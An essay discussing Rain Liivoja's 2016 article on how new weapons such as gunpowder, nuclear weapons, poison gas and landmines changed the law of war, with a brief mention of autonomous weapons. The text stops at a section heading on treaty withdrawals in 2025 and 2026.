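# Rain Liivoja on how new weapons changed the law of war, and what follows for autonomous weapons

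## What the article asks, and the three kinds of rule it distinguishes

The law of war is the set of international rules that govern conduct in war, such as whom soldiers may attack, how they must treat prisoners and which weapons they may not use. Weapons change faster than treaties do, and every new generation of weapons brings proposals for new rules. In the first half of the 2010s, campaigners organised against armed drones, commentators called for a Geneva Convention on cyber warfare, and researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics signed an open letter about autonomous weapons.

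In *Technological change and the evolution of the law of war* (2016), an opinion note of about twenty pages in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, the international lawyer Rain Liivoja starts from proposals of this sort. The issue is dated 2015, but the note went online in October 2016. Liivoja was then at the University of Melbourne and moved to the University of Queensland in 2018, according to a profile on The Conversation. The university now lists Liivoja as a professor and deputy dean who works on the legal problems that military science and technology raise.

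By 2016, lawyers had examined at length whether existing law could cope with drones, cyber operations and other new technologies, but had paid much less attention to how it had coped with earlier ones. Liivoja asks when new weapons changed the law of war and when they did not. Much of the note discusses two obstacles to answering this question. Lawyers have rarely engaged seriously with the history of their own subject, and scholars disagree about how far technology shapes war. Liivoja then suggests some of what a better-informed history might show, using cases that include gunpowder, nuclear weapons, poison gas and landmines. The aim is modest, and Liivoja offers no "history lessons" for policy. The note does not address whether states should conclude new treaties on emerging weapons, and it only briefly mentions autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human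 intervention once activated.

The reticence is sensible, because people with opposite aims can argue from novelty. Liivoja cites a January 2002 memorandum in which Alberto Gonzales, then counsel to President George W. Bush, argued that the fight against terrorism was a new kind of war and made parts of the Geneva Conventions obsolete. Gonzales was arguing for less law, whereas campaigners against drones appeal to novelty to get more. Anyone who wrote the history to help either side would probably find the precedents they wanted.

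Liivoja uses the main terms of the title broadly. "Law of war" covers both international humanitarian law, which limits how parties fight and protects people who are not fighting, and arms control law, which restricts particular weapons and often governs their development, stockpiling and transfer as well as their use. Lawyers often treat these as separate fields, but a history of a weapon may need to cover both. For example, a ban on using gas in battle belongs to humanitarian law, while a duty to destroy the stockpile belongs to arms control. Liivoja also cites work by Robert Mathews and Timothy McCormack on how humanitarian principles affected the negotiation of arms control treaties.

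The article also uses "technology" broadly, to cover techniques as well as objects. Treaties cover both too. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that added rules on the conduct of hostilities to the Geneva Conventions, regulates "methods or means of warfare" together. A submarine is a means, but the legal dispute over submarines in the First World War was largely about a method, sinking merchant ships without warning. The 1977 convention on environmental modification bans certain hostile uses of techniques for manipulating natural processes, without singling out any particular object.

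### A law without a past

Liivoja draws his description of the usual literature from Kieran Tranter, a legal scholar who in 2011 called a way of writing that much legal work on technology shares the "law and technology enterprise". Tranter says such work follows a template. Roughly, an author picks a technology that is new or about to arrive, describes the good and bad futures it might bring, assesses existing law against them, finds the law inadequate and recommends reform.

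Writing on new weapons fits the template well, and there is plenty of it. Liivoja lists two edited books and four journal volumes or issues on the subject from 2012 to 2015 alone, plus three journals devoted to cyber or information warfare. This literature discusses whether the law is adequate now and how it could be fixed, but leaves out the law's history. That is a gap, because whether existing law can cope with a new weapon is partly a question of fact, and much of the evidence is historical.

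Tranter later made a similar complaint outside military law. In *Disrupting Technology Disrupting Law* (2017), Tranter argued that legal talk of "disruption" is presentist and lacks both a sense of the past and a coherent vision of the future. Tranter also found it contradictory, because the same writers who describe a tsunami of change expect law to survive it in its familiar modern forms. In the chapter *From Law and Technology to Law as Technology* (2021), Tranter traced the habit to constant calls for law to "keep up", which push lawyers and legislators to turn from what is to what could be.

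Military historians do not fill the gap. The general histories that Liivoja cites cover the law in only a few pages each, mainly two in the case of John Keegan's *A History of Warfare*. Liivoja does name several good histories of the law itself, including Maurice Keen's book on the late Middle Ages, Geoffrey Best's *Humanity in Warfare*, Stephen Neff's general history of war and the law of nations, and three volumes by Alexander Gillespie. The complaint is therefore only that people who write about new weapons seldom consult these histories.

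Legal training is part of the reason. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Liivoja cites, an interpreter must take account of what the parties have done since they made a treaty and may consult the records of its drafting. Lawyers therefore look at the past, but to interpret a treaty they rarely need to go back further than its negotiation.

### The origin myth

Most lawyers know the longer history of international humanitarian law through a story that Liivoja calls its "origin myth". The story begins with ages of unrestrained slaughter and reaches its turning point in the 1860s, when three texts appeared. In April 1863 the Union side in the American Civil War issued General Order No. 100, a code of conduct for its armies, better known as the Lieber Code after its drafter, Francis Lieber. In August 1864 a diplomatic conference adopted the first Geneva Convention, on the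 care of wounded soldiers. In December 1868, at St Petersburg, a group of governments renounced explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grammes.

The story is easy to find in reputable sources. Kolb, in *The main epochs of modern international humanitarian law since 1864*, reports that writers normally date the birth of modern humanitarian law to the creation of the Red Cross after the battle of Solferino (1859). Levie, a law professor and retired US Army colonel, opens his article *History of the law of war on land* (2000) with the darker half of the story: "For many millennia there was no such thing as humanity in land warfare." He then goes straight to the slaughter of the Midianites in the Book of Numbers.

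Levie's sentence is about humanity, but the myth depends on reading it as a claim about law, and Liivoja objects that these are different things. Lawyers commonly describe the modern rules as a compromise between military necessity, which permits the force required to defeat the enemy, and humanity, the concern to spare people suffering. But a law built on necessity alone would still restrain fighters, because it would forbid anything victory does not require. It would rule out torturing captives for sport, for example, without any appeal to compassion. It is harder to say how much restraint such a law produced, because a rule based on necessity stops protecting people once a commander can show that a cruel act was useful, and many cruel acts are. The objection establishes that there was law before there was much humanity in it, but leaves open how much good the law did. Liivoja has kept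 an interest in the role of pragmatism in the law's development, which comes up in a later episode of the podcast Law and the Future of War.

The texts of the 1860s put into writing customs that soldiers and jurists already recognised. Liivoja cites the historian Martti Koskenniemi, who called the Lieber Code "a compilation of humanitarian principles taken from publicists from Grotius onwards". (Publicists are legal writers; Hugo Grotius was a Dutch jurist of the early seventeenth century.) The point is strong for the Lieber Code and fairly strong for the Geneva Convention, since eighteenth-century commanders had often made local agreements about each other's wounded. It is weaker for the St Petersburg Declaration, because the Russian army had developed its exploding bullet only in the 1860s, too recently for any custom about such bullets to have grown up. The idea behind the ban, that a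 weapon should not make wounds worse for no military purpose, was older.

In Liivoja's account, the law of war began before the 1860s, and humanitarian values came to dominate it only after that decade. Liivoja cites Alexander (2015), who found in *A short history of international humanitarian law* that the term "international humanitarian law" first appeared in the 1970s. The term came out of the work of several groups with different aims, and the Additional Protocols of 1977 then codified the new idea. Liivoja also did a rough check of the phrase "humanitarian law" in Google's corpus of digitised books, which points to the same decade.

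A phrase can be newer than the thing it names. *Lex Innocentium (697 AD)* presents a seventh-century Irish law by Adomnán of Iona as anticipating the thinking behind the Geneva Conventions, and adds that historians of the laws of war are largely unaware of it. This example supports Liivoja's case against the myth, but it also limits what the argument about the 1970s can prove, because it shows that compassion had a place in the law long before 1864. The defensible claim is that compassion was for a long time one motive among several.

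Honour also shaped the law of war, though the standard account leaves it out. Liivoja (2015) explains in *Chivalry without a Horse* that chivalry in the broadest sense was the ethos of the knight, the mounted fighter who dominated medieval European battlefields, and that it covered everything from conduct in battle to courtly love. A knight who spared a captured opponent honoured an obligation to a man of his own class, from whom he could also expect a ransom, but he owed much less to a peasant archer. Humanity and necessity do not fully explain rules that depended on class in this way.

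Something similar survives in modern law. Additional Protocol I forbids killing an enemy by perfidy, for instance by pretending to surrender, but allows camouflage, decoys and false information. Both kinds of trick may kill the same number of people, but perfidy betrays a trust that the law requires the enemy to place. The rule also has a practical justification, since nobody would accept a surrender if white flags were often false, but soldiers felt bound by it as a matter of honour long before anyone wrote it into a treaty.

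### The ban of 1139

Ideas of honour and sin also influenced rules about weapons, and the best-known example is the church's ban on the crossbow. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council, a general assembly of the Western church, forbade anyone to practise against Christians the "deadly and God-detested art" of slingers and archers, in the Medieval Sourcebook's translation. The ban is popularly associated with the crossbow because the Latin word translated as "slingers" more often means crossbowmen. The penalty was anathema, a solemn form of excommunication. On its face, this was a rule against particular weapons, made more than seven centuries before the St Petersburg Declaration.

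Historians are unsure what the canon was for. H. J. Schroeder, whose 1937 translation the Sourcebook reproduces, thought it was probably aimed at a sort of tournament in which men shot for wagers. If so, it was hardly a rule of war. Marek (2023), in *Prohibition of the Use of a Bow and Crossbow*, reads it as a ban on both weapons in combat between Christians, but one that had little effect on medieval armies. Theologians and church lawyers held that it did not apply in a just war, and since few rulers have thought their own wars unjust, that exception could cover almost any war. In Marek's view, the council's main purpose was to limit war itself. Knights may also have disliked a weapon with which a commoner could kill them from a distance.

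The canon is good evidence, on Marek's reading, that twelfth-century churchmen regarded weapons as a proper subject for general legislation, but it is poor evidence that such legislation could keep a useful weapon off the battlefield.

### Specific, neutral and indifferent

Whether a new weapon changed the law depends on which part of the law one looks at. Liivoja sorts the rules by how they relate to technology, drawing on the work of Bert-Jaap Koops and Chris Reed, who had debated whether regulation of information technology should be "technology-neutral".

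A technology-specific rule governs one named kind of technology. For example, Article 23(a) of the regulations annexed to the Fourth Hague Convention of 1907 forbids the use of poison or poisoned weapons. Such rules need not concern weapons or impose bans. Liivoja cites the treaty provisions on medical aircraft, which cover subjects such as markings, signals and flight plans. Under Additional Protocol I, an enemy may order a medical aircraft to land for inspection but must let it fly on if everything is in order.

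A technology-neutral rule applies to weapons in general and prohibits those that have certain effects. Article 35(2) of Additional Protocol I, for example, bans weapons and methods "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". The rule names no device, so it applies even to weapons that nobody had thought of when the protocol was adopted in 1977. Article 36 adds a procedure, known as a weapons review, in which a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

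Other rules govern conduct regardless of the technology used. Liivoja calls them technology-indifferent. For example, Article 13 of the Third Geneva Convention of 1949 requires humane treatment of prisoners of war, whether the captor carries a musket or flies a drone.

The line between technology-neutral and technology-indifferent rules is thin, as the ban on indiscriminate attacks shows. Under Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, if it uses a method or means that *cannot* be so directed, or if it uses one whose effects cannot be limited as the treaty requires. The last two clauses concern what a weapon can do and are technology-neutral in Liivoja's sense. The first is technology-indifferent because it concerns what the attacker does, and a soldier can break it even with a highly accurate rifle.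 The same treaty paragraph therefore contains rules of both kinds, which matters when asking whether "the law on indiscriminate attacks" covers a new weapon.

Liivoja's terms also fit older law. At the council of 1139, the canon on archery was technology-specific. Two other canons were indifferent to technology, so they would not have needed revision when a new weapon appeared. One declared priests, monks, travellers, merchants and farming people, along with their plough animals and sheep, safe at all times. The other enforced the truce of God, which forbade fighting from sunset on Wednesday to sunrise on Monday and through several whole seasons of the church year.

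The classification helps to identify the problem a new weapon raises under each kind of rule. A lawyer applying a technology-specific rule has to ask whether the weapon fits the rule's definition, and a small design change may take it outside. A technology-neutral rule doesn't depend on such a definition, but applying it requires knowing what the weapon does, and at first that knowledge may be scarce or disputed. A technology-indifferent rule stays the same, although new equipment can make it much harder to obey. For example, a submarine captain has the same duty to rescue shipwrecked sailors as a cruiser captain, but has very little room to take them aboard.

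## Gunpowder and nuclear weapons: when a new weapon changes the general rules

A new weapon can lead directly to a rule about that technology when governments dislike what it does and agree to restrict it, as they did with the exploding bullet in 1868. General rules, such as those on prisoners or attacks, change less directly. In *Technological change and the evolution of the law of war*, Liivoja describes a two-step process in which technology changes the character of warfare, and the changed warfare then alters the law. On this account, a weapon can be terrible or technically astonishing without changing the general rules. Liivoja's main evidence is the contrast between gunpowder, which helped to change those rules, and the atomic bomb, which largely did not.

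The direct route is well documented. The International Court of Justice (1996) observed in an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that new means of combat had made some specific prohibitions necessary "without calling into question the longstanding principles". Its examples included dum-dum bullets, asphyxiating gases, and the mines and incendiary weapons that states restricted in 1980. The two-step route is harder to show because it depends on a claim about military history that historians dispute.

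### Does technology drive warfare?

The Israeli historian Martin van Creveld, whose *Technology and War* Liivoja cites, is near one end of the dispute. When the book appeared in 1988, Kirkus Reviews summarized its thesis as the claim that war is "permeated by technology and governed by it". Van Creveld defined technology so broadly that it included an attitude towards life and a method for solving problems. That makes the thesis easier to defend but less informative about any particular weapon.

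The American historian Roland (2009), in *War and Technology*, also ranks technology above every other outside influence on how armies fight. Roland imagines Alexander the Great commanding coalition forces in Afghanistan in 2008. Alexander, who had fought there, would understand surprise, manoeuvre and the terrain, but not the aircraft, satellites and computers. Even so, Roland denies that technology *determines* how armies fight or who wins. Chariots dominated war in the Near East for centuries, and the Egyptians and Hittites may have used 5,000 of them at Kadesh in 1275 BCE. Within a century chariots had lost their dominance, and historians still disagree about why.

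Roland prefers an image from the medievalist Lynn White, in which a new technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. Between the world wars, for example, Britain and the United States developed strategic bombers while the main continental powers concentrated on fighters, because geography gave them different needs. Roland adds that people choose which doors to open, since armed forces pay for the research that produces their weapons. Roland (2020) later concluded in *Is military technology deterministic?* that nothing in human behaviour is deterministic.

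The dispute over determinism matters to lawyers because the law can help shape which weapons armies adopt and how they use them only if people make those choices. If technology dictated how armies fight, the law could only follow. Liivoja's mechanism does not depend on determinism, only on the weaker claim that some technologies, once enough armies have adopted them, change fighting so much that the old rules no longer fit.

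Historians do not agree on which technologies those are. In the 1990s American strategists popularised the phrase "revolution in military affairs" for a fundamental change in warfare, which Military Strategy Magazine describes as a convergence of new weapons, organisations and doctrines. Max Boot's *War Made New*, another of Liivoja's sources, arranges five centuries of history around such revolutions. Roland is sceptical and sees the American version as one of many supposedly irresistible advantages that faded. He points out that insurgents in Iraq fought a high-tech army with low-tech methods.

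This gap is a problem for Liivoja's argument. If only a deep change in warfare can change the general rules, readers need a way to recognise a deep change without checking whether the rules changed. Otherwise, no case could disprove the claim. This section therefore examines the military change and the legal change separately in the two main cases, gunpowder and nuclear weapons.

### Gunpowder and the knights' law of arms

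In late medieval Western Europe, the most developed rules for fighters were the law of arms, the customary law of the knightly class. It dealt in detail with ransoms, spoils, safe conducts and prisoners' promises to their captors, and courts of chivalry heard disputes about them. Like the chivalric ethos behind it, the law mainly protected men of that class.

Even knights could not rely completely on the law of arms. At Agincourt in 1415, Henry V feared a new attack and ordered his men to kill their French prisoners. According to the chronicler Jean de Wavrin, the captors did not want to lose the ransoms, so the king gave the task to a squire with two hundred archers. The story shows that the law of arms depended heavily on money and rank, and did little to restrain men who had little of either.

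In Liivoja's account, infantry with missile weapons displaced the mounted knight, and military codes that applied to all soldiers replaced a law built around knights. This could happen because an archer or musketeer kills from too far away for an opponent to offer his sword and name his family. A commander whose army consists mostly of such men cannot keep order by appealing to knightly honour, so he issues rules for everyone and punishes those who break them. The articles of war that Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden issued in 1621 are a well-known example. Such codes were a large change in the general rules because they bound a man as a soldier, whatever his birth or weapon.

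The problem is gunpowder's role, because the infantry's rise began before firearms mattered much on the battlefield. English longbowmen broke French cavalry charges at Crécy in 1346. At Courtrai in 1302, Flemish townsmen with spears and heavy clubs defeated a French army of knights and killed many whom other knights would have held for ransom. The historian Clifford Rogers has argued for a separate "infantry revolution" in the fourteenth century, followed by an artillery revolution in the fifteenth. He also thinks that battles became bloodier as common infantry came to dominate them, partly because these men took fewer prisoners.

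Some of the legal codes also predate the widespread use of handguns. In 1385, when handguns were still a minor weapon, Richard II issued ordinances at Durham for his whole army as it marched against Scotland, including rules against robbing churches and violating women. If codes for all ranks were already appearing in the age of the longbow, firearms can at most have reinforced a development that began without them. Liivoja's phrase "missile weapons" can include the longbow, but the case is then more about infantry than gunpowder.

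The growth of the state offers a rival explanation. A king who pays his soldiers can make rules for them, including the nobles. In 1439 Charles VII of France claimed the sole right to raise troops and made captains answerable for their men's crimes, and in 1445 he set up permanent paid companies with heavy cavalry at their core. In this case, royal discipline reached mounted warriors while they were still the most prestigious part of the army, so their displacement by infantry cannot explain it.

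Historians have debated for decades whether new weapons led to stronger states or stronger states came first. In a 1955 lecture that started the modern debate on the "military revolution", Michael Roberts argued that new infantry tactics with firearms required drill and larger armies, which in turn required stronger states. Geoffrey Parker gave more weight to artillery and the fortresses designed to resist it. Jeremy Black has reversed much of the argument, holding that more stable governments came first and made large armies possible, at least in the case of the great armies of the later seventeenth century. In Liivoja's causal chain from weapon to law, the state is therefore an intermediate step on Roberts's view but closer to an independent cause on Black's.

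The gunpowder case is good evidence that changes in warfare can change general rules, because warfare did change and a law for knights gave way to a law for soldiers. The evidence that a weapon set off this process is much weaker.

### The bomb and the general rules

When states rewrote the rules on the conduct of hostilities in the 1970s, they did not write them around the atomic bomb, even though it seems the most likely weapon in history to force lawyers to start again. The conference that produced Additional Protocol I held no substantive debate on nuclear weapons, and several governments declared that the treaty was not meant to govern them. Liivoja lists declarations made by the United Kingdom and the United States when they signed, and by nine states when they ratified, including Canada, France, Germany and again the United Kingdom.

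The British text, in *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom* (1998), confines "the rules introduced by the Protocol" to conventional weapons and leaves other rules of international law as they were. Older customary rules that the protocol merely restated therefore still apply to a British nuclear strike. William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, writes that all states must take constant care to spare civilians in nuclear operations, while some of the more detailed precautions in planning an attack bind only parties to the protocol that made no nuclear statement. The general rules therefore stayed the same, but some of them do not apply to some states' nuclear operations.

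In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. In July 1996 the court found unanimously that any threat or use of nuclear weapons must be compatible with the law of armed conflict, including international humanitarian law. The nuclear powers had not contested this, and Russia, Britain and the United States had all told the court that the law applied. No state had argued that nuclear weapons were exempt because they were new. The court held that humanitarian law covers every weapon, past, present or future.

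The judges split seven to seven on the other finding, which passed on President Mohammed Bedjaoui's casting vote. The court held that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict, but that it could not conclude definitively whether it would be lawful in an extreme circumstance of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake.

The seven judges who voted against did so for different reasons, so the tie does not show how many judges thought nuclear weapons lawful. The United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) records that Judges Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma also voted against the court's finding, adopted by eleven votes to three, that international law contained no comprehensive and universal ban on these weapons. Vice-President Schwebel, by contrast, dissented because he believed that the threat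 or use of nuclear weapons could be lawful in extraordinary circumstances, and he complained that the court had found no law on the most important question.

Both findings fit Liivoja's claim that the general rules survived the bomb, though the second left them less certain. The judges reached it partly because they felt unable to ignore the policy of deterrence, which much of the international community had followed for years. Judge Shi, who voted with the majority, objected that deterrence was a policy and had no value as evidence of customary law. Whoever was right, the bomb had, through deterrence, made the general rules uncertain in one extreme situation.

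Liivoja's explanation of the nuclear case also centers on deterrence. Nuclear weapons changed how states deter one another more than they changed ordinary fighting. Soldiers still used rifles, artillery and aircraft after 1945, so the first of the two steps never fully happened and there was little reason to change the general rules.

One can object that the bomb changed much more than that. *War and Technology* (2007), an essay from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), argues that Hiroshima was the only time technology changed the nature of war itself. Every earlier weapon had eventually met a countermeasure, but there was no effective defence against nuclear weapons. A state could therefore no longer count on surviving a war even if it won, and large-scale war between nuclear-armed countries disappeared.

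Roland uses "war" for a condition a state is in and "warfare" for the physical activity of fighting. Nuclear weapons did much to change when powerful states go to war, but rather little to change how their soldiers fight. Liivoja and the FPRI essay can both be right, because the general rules at issue govern the fighting.

A subtler objection is that the bomb may have changed ordinary fighting indirectly. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a security think tank in Washington, wrote in *The Bomb, Escalation, and the Humanitarian Pledge* (2015) that under the threat of nuclear war, combat moved from large conventional campaigns towards limited and irregular wars. Irregular war did change the general rules. Additional Protocol I extended the law of international conflicts to certain wars of national liberation and made it easier for guerrillas to qualify as combatants. If the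 bomb pushed violence into such wars, it changed the general rules in the two steps that Liivoja describes. This indirect effect is possible but probably small, because the end of the colonial empires explains those provisions more simply, and Krepon's own examples of large conventional campaigns, from Korea to Iraq, all date from after Hiroshima.

States adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017, the year after Liivoja's article came out, and it entered into force in 2021. According to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026), 101 countries have joined or are joining. All nine nuclear-armed states have stayed out, as have the NATO countries, South Korea, Australia and Japan, which rely on American nuclear protection. The parties held their first review conference in New York, starting on 30 November 2026. According to Arete News'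 *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026), they agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off setting up a trust fund to do so.

The treaty is consistent with Liivoja's conclusion, because it is a technology-specific rule that states adopted directly in response to the bomb. It also doesn't remove the obstacle the court identified in 1996, that continued adherence to deterrence was hindering the emergence of a customary ban. But the treaty does show that the bomb has affected the law of war. If arms control counts as part of that law, as it does for Liivoja, the bomb has produced many rules on testing, proliferation, nuclear-free zones and now possession and use, though nearly all of them are specific to nuclear weapons.

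### How much two cases can prove

Gunpowder and nuclear weapons differ in many ways besides their effect on ordinary fighting, including how often they have been used. Armies used firearms constantly for centuries, whereas only one state has used nuclear weapons in war, on two days in August 1945. Soldiers' practice shapes customary rules, and there has been almost no such practice with nuclear weapons.

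The law was also different, which may matter more. The law of arms depended on a particular kind of fighter, so it was vulnerable when other kinds began to fight. By 1945 the main principles were general. States had already agreed that the right to choose means of injuring the enemy was not unlimited, without specifying which means. Perhaps the atomic bomb did not change the general rules because those rules, unlike the knights', already covered weapons that nobody had invented. If so, general rules have become harder for any new technology, including autonomy in weapons, to displace, however much it changes the fighting.

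It is hard to tell from these cases alone which of the two explanations is right. A better test would be whether general principles already in place held when a new technology transformed ordinary fighting. Aircraft did this in the Second World War, and the detailed rules on attacks that states adopted in 1977 were partly a response to the bombing of cities. That favours Liivoja's explanation, although the rules came more than thirty years after the war and developed the older principle of sparing civilians without replacing it.

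### The stirrup and the steam engine

Liivoja also suggests that the technology that matters most may not be a weapon, and cites the stirrup and the steam engine as evidence. In 1962 Lynn White argued that stirrups gave a rider a firm enough seat to strike with the full force of a charging horse. In his account, the Frankish ruler Charles Martel recognized this advantage in the 730s and granted land to men who would fight as heavy cavalry, which gave rise to feudalism and its class of knights. If White was right, the stirrup helped create the society whose law of arms the infantry later undermined.

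Later research has undermined most of this argument. Hemming, in *The Great Stirrup Controversy*, recounts how Bernard Bachrach and D. A. Bullough refuted the documentary case in 1970. Pictorial evidence suggests that stirrups came into use in the West at least a century after White's date. Peter Connolly then reconstructed Roman saddles, and Ann Hyland tested one on horseback, showing that a rider could fight at close quarters with a heavy lance without stirrups. The Anglo-Saxons knew of stirrups but did not use them against the Normans at Hastings in 1066. This fits Roland's image of the open door rather well, but the stirrup is poor evidence that a humble invention transformed warfare, let alone its law.

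The steam engine is a much better example. Navies with steamships no longer depended on the wind, but they needed coal, which raised the new legal question of how much fuel a neutral port could sell to a warship of a country at war. The Thirteenth Hague Convention of 1907 allowed enough to reach the nearest port in the ship's own country, and then generally no more from the same neutral state for three months.

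On land, railways let governments gather and supply far larger armies. In 1859 France sent much of its army towards Italy by rail, and the medical services did not keep up. After the battle of Solferino that June, thousands of wounded men lay without care. Henry Dunant's account of them led to the Red Cross and the Geneva Convention of 1864, which protected the wounded whatever had injured them. Railways were one of the technologies behind the convention, although armies had abandoned their wounded long before railways, and Dunant's book might have found readers in any case.

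## Poison gas, landmines and blinding lasers: how rules on particular weapons fare

Bans on particular weapons tend to have problems after governments agree on them, because a ban covers only the weapons its wording describes and may last only while governments think they can do without those weapons. In *Technological change and the evolution of the law of war*, Liivoja uses poison gas to show how wording can limit a ban. The paper also discusses landmines, which were already an old weapon when governments banned them, and blinding lasers, which governments banned before the weapon had spread.

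### Gas and the words "sole object"

In July 1899, at the first Hague peace conference, governments agreed not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". No army had such shells yet. The American delegate, Admiral Alfred Thayer Mahan, argued that nobody could therefore prove them inhumane, and the United States did not join. France, Germany and Russia joined, and Britain followed in 1907.

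The drafters covered only shells whose sole purpose was to spread poison gas, because ordinary high-explosive shells also give off poisonous fumes and no government meant to give those shells up. This left two ways around the rule, and the German army used both in the First World War.

The first was to give the shell a second purpose. In October 1914, near Neuve-Chapelle in northern France, German artillery fired about 3,000 shells that held shrapnel balls packed in an irritant powder. Because the shrapnel could wound men in the usual way, spreading the irritant was not the shell's "sole object". The French troops barely noticed the powder. (French soldiers had already fired rifle grenades filled with tear gas that August, with little more effect.)

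The second way was to release the gas without a projectile. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened nearly 6,000 cylinders and let the wind carry about 150 tonnes of chlorine into the French lines. Read literally, the declaration did not apply, because it covered only projectiles.

Armies soon stopped bothering with such distinctions. In 1916 French gunners at Verdun fired shells filled with phosgene, a gas that damages the lungs, and German gunners replied with a similar compound. Those shells existed to spread gas, so both sides were now breaking the rule. The declaration of 1899 bound the belligerents only until a state outside it joined the war, which the United States did in April 1917. It was therefore no longer in force between the two sides when German artillery introduced mustard gas that July.

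The chlorine attack may still have been unlawful, because the Hague regulations already banned poison and poisoned weapons, and chlorine is poisonous. But a German lawyer could reply that governments would not have needed a separate declaration on gas if the older ban had covered it. This argument is not conclusive, since governments often restate a rule for emphasis, but it shows how a narrow rule can weaken a broader one by suggesting that the broader rule never covered the weapon.

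The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed both gaps. It bans the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases, and of all analogous liquids, materials or devices". The ban is not limited to projectiles, so it covers gas released from cylinders, and it applies to gas shells whether or not they have another purpose. The word "liquids" also covers mustard gas, which is an oily liquid at ordinary temperatures.

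Only the ban on use remained. States could still make and store gas, and many joined on condition that they could use it in retaliation, so the protocol became a promise not to use gas first. Italy broke the protocol in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Iraq did so repeatedly in its war with Iran in the 1980s. Governments also disagreed for decades about whether the protocol's phrase "other gases" included tear gas.

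### Narrow rules and broad ones

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 goes much further. Its parties may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they have. Its broad definition covers any toxic chemical, and the ingredients for making it, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the convention, such as medicine, farming and industry. The types and quantities a state holds must fit the peaceful purpose it gives for them.

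A definition based on purpose is hard to evade, because a chemist cannot escape it by inventing a new compound. But it is also hard to verify, because an inspector who finds a tank of chlorine at a waterworks, where it is used to disinfect drinking water, cannot see what the owner intends. The 1899 rule was easy to verify, since anyone could open a shell and check for shrapnel, but an army could evade it by adding some. Liivoja presents this as a trade-off in which narrow rules are easy to evade and broad ones are hard to verify.

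The convention deals with the trade-off by separating the ban, which covers every toxic chemical, from the inspections. An annex lists particular chemicals in three groups, according to how dangerous they are and how much civilian industry needs them. States must declare their work with these chemicals to an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The Hoover Institution describes the inspectorate's powers as intrusive and credits monitoring, together with near-universal condemnation, with strengthening the taboo. The powers look somewhat weaker in practice, because although any party may demand a challenge inspection of another at short notice, none did so in the convention's first quarter-century.

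Chlorine is not on the list, and its recent use shows why the ban has to cover more chemicals than the inspections do. In January 2023 the organisation's investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma in April 2018. The chemical and the container were much the same as at Ypres. This time the ban's wording left no loophole, but it did not prevent the attack.

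The list also has to be updated as chemists develop new agents, and this can be slow. Soviet chemists developed the nerve agents known as Novichoks from the 1970s, and one of them, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the programme in the early 1990s. The agents were still not on the list in March 2018, when attackers used one against the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England. In November 2019, three years after Liivoja's article came out, the parties agreed on the first additions to the list. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands had proposed one set, and Russia another. The changes took effect in June 2020.

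The Salisbury attack was a breach even before the change, since the general definition covers any chemical used to poison people. The additions required states to declare these agents and gave inspectors something definite to look for. A slow update therefore leaves a gap in the inspections but not in the ban, where a gap would seem much more serious.

### Landmines, "newly controversial"

Landmines were already an old weapon by the 1990s. In 1726 the German writer Hanns Friedrich von Fleming described a buried pot of gunpowder, packed with fragments, that went off when someone trod on it or caught a wire. Liivoja, who relies on Mike Croll's *The History of Landmines* for the weapon's early history, calls mines "newly controversial" rather than new, an idea from the legal scholar Thérèse Murphy. Calls for regulation may follow a change in attitudes or in how armies use a weapon, long after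 its invention.

Mines had caused controversy before. In May 1862, during the American Civil War, Confederate troops under Gabriel Rains left buried shells as they withdrew from Yorktown, Virginia. The Union commander, George McClellan, called this murderous and barbarous. Rains's superior, James Longstreet, forbade him to lay more. The Confederate secretary of war then ruled that mines were acceptable for defending a position or delaying a pursuit, but not merely for killing a few of the enemy.

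Those officers were worried about soldiers and about fair fighting. In the late twentieth century, people began to worry about the farmers and children who stepped on mines years after a war had ended. This was partly because the technology had changed. Manufacturers had made mines cheap, small and largely of plastic, which made them hard to detect, and aircraft could scatter them by the thousand. Armies and guerrillas then laid huge numbers in Cambodia, Angola and Afghanistan, often without maps. So "newly controversial" somewhat understates how far technology had changed the problem since Fleming's pot of gunpowder.

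A protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty on particular weapons, allowed landmines but restricted their use. Armies could not aim them at civilians or lay them indiscriminately, and had to record any minefields they had planned in advance. The protocol covered wars between states, though many of the worst minefields came from civil wars. In 1996, governments extended it to civil wars, required anti-personnel mines to be detectable, and limited them more tightly than anti-tank mines.

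Campaigners wanted a complete ban, which the CCW could not deliver because it works by consensus. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts how Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed the CCW. In October 1996, at the end of a conference of 50 states in Ottawa, he invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. 122 countries signed it in December 1997. The parties promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields.

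The treaty covers only mines designed to explode because of a person's presence or contact. It does not ban mines that a soldier detonates by remote control or mines designed for vehicles. The rule is fairly narrow, but outsiders can check compliance because they can count stocks and see minefields. By 2026, according to Global Rift, 94 countries had destroyed more than 55 million mines between them. The number of states with contaminated land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

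### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

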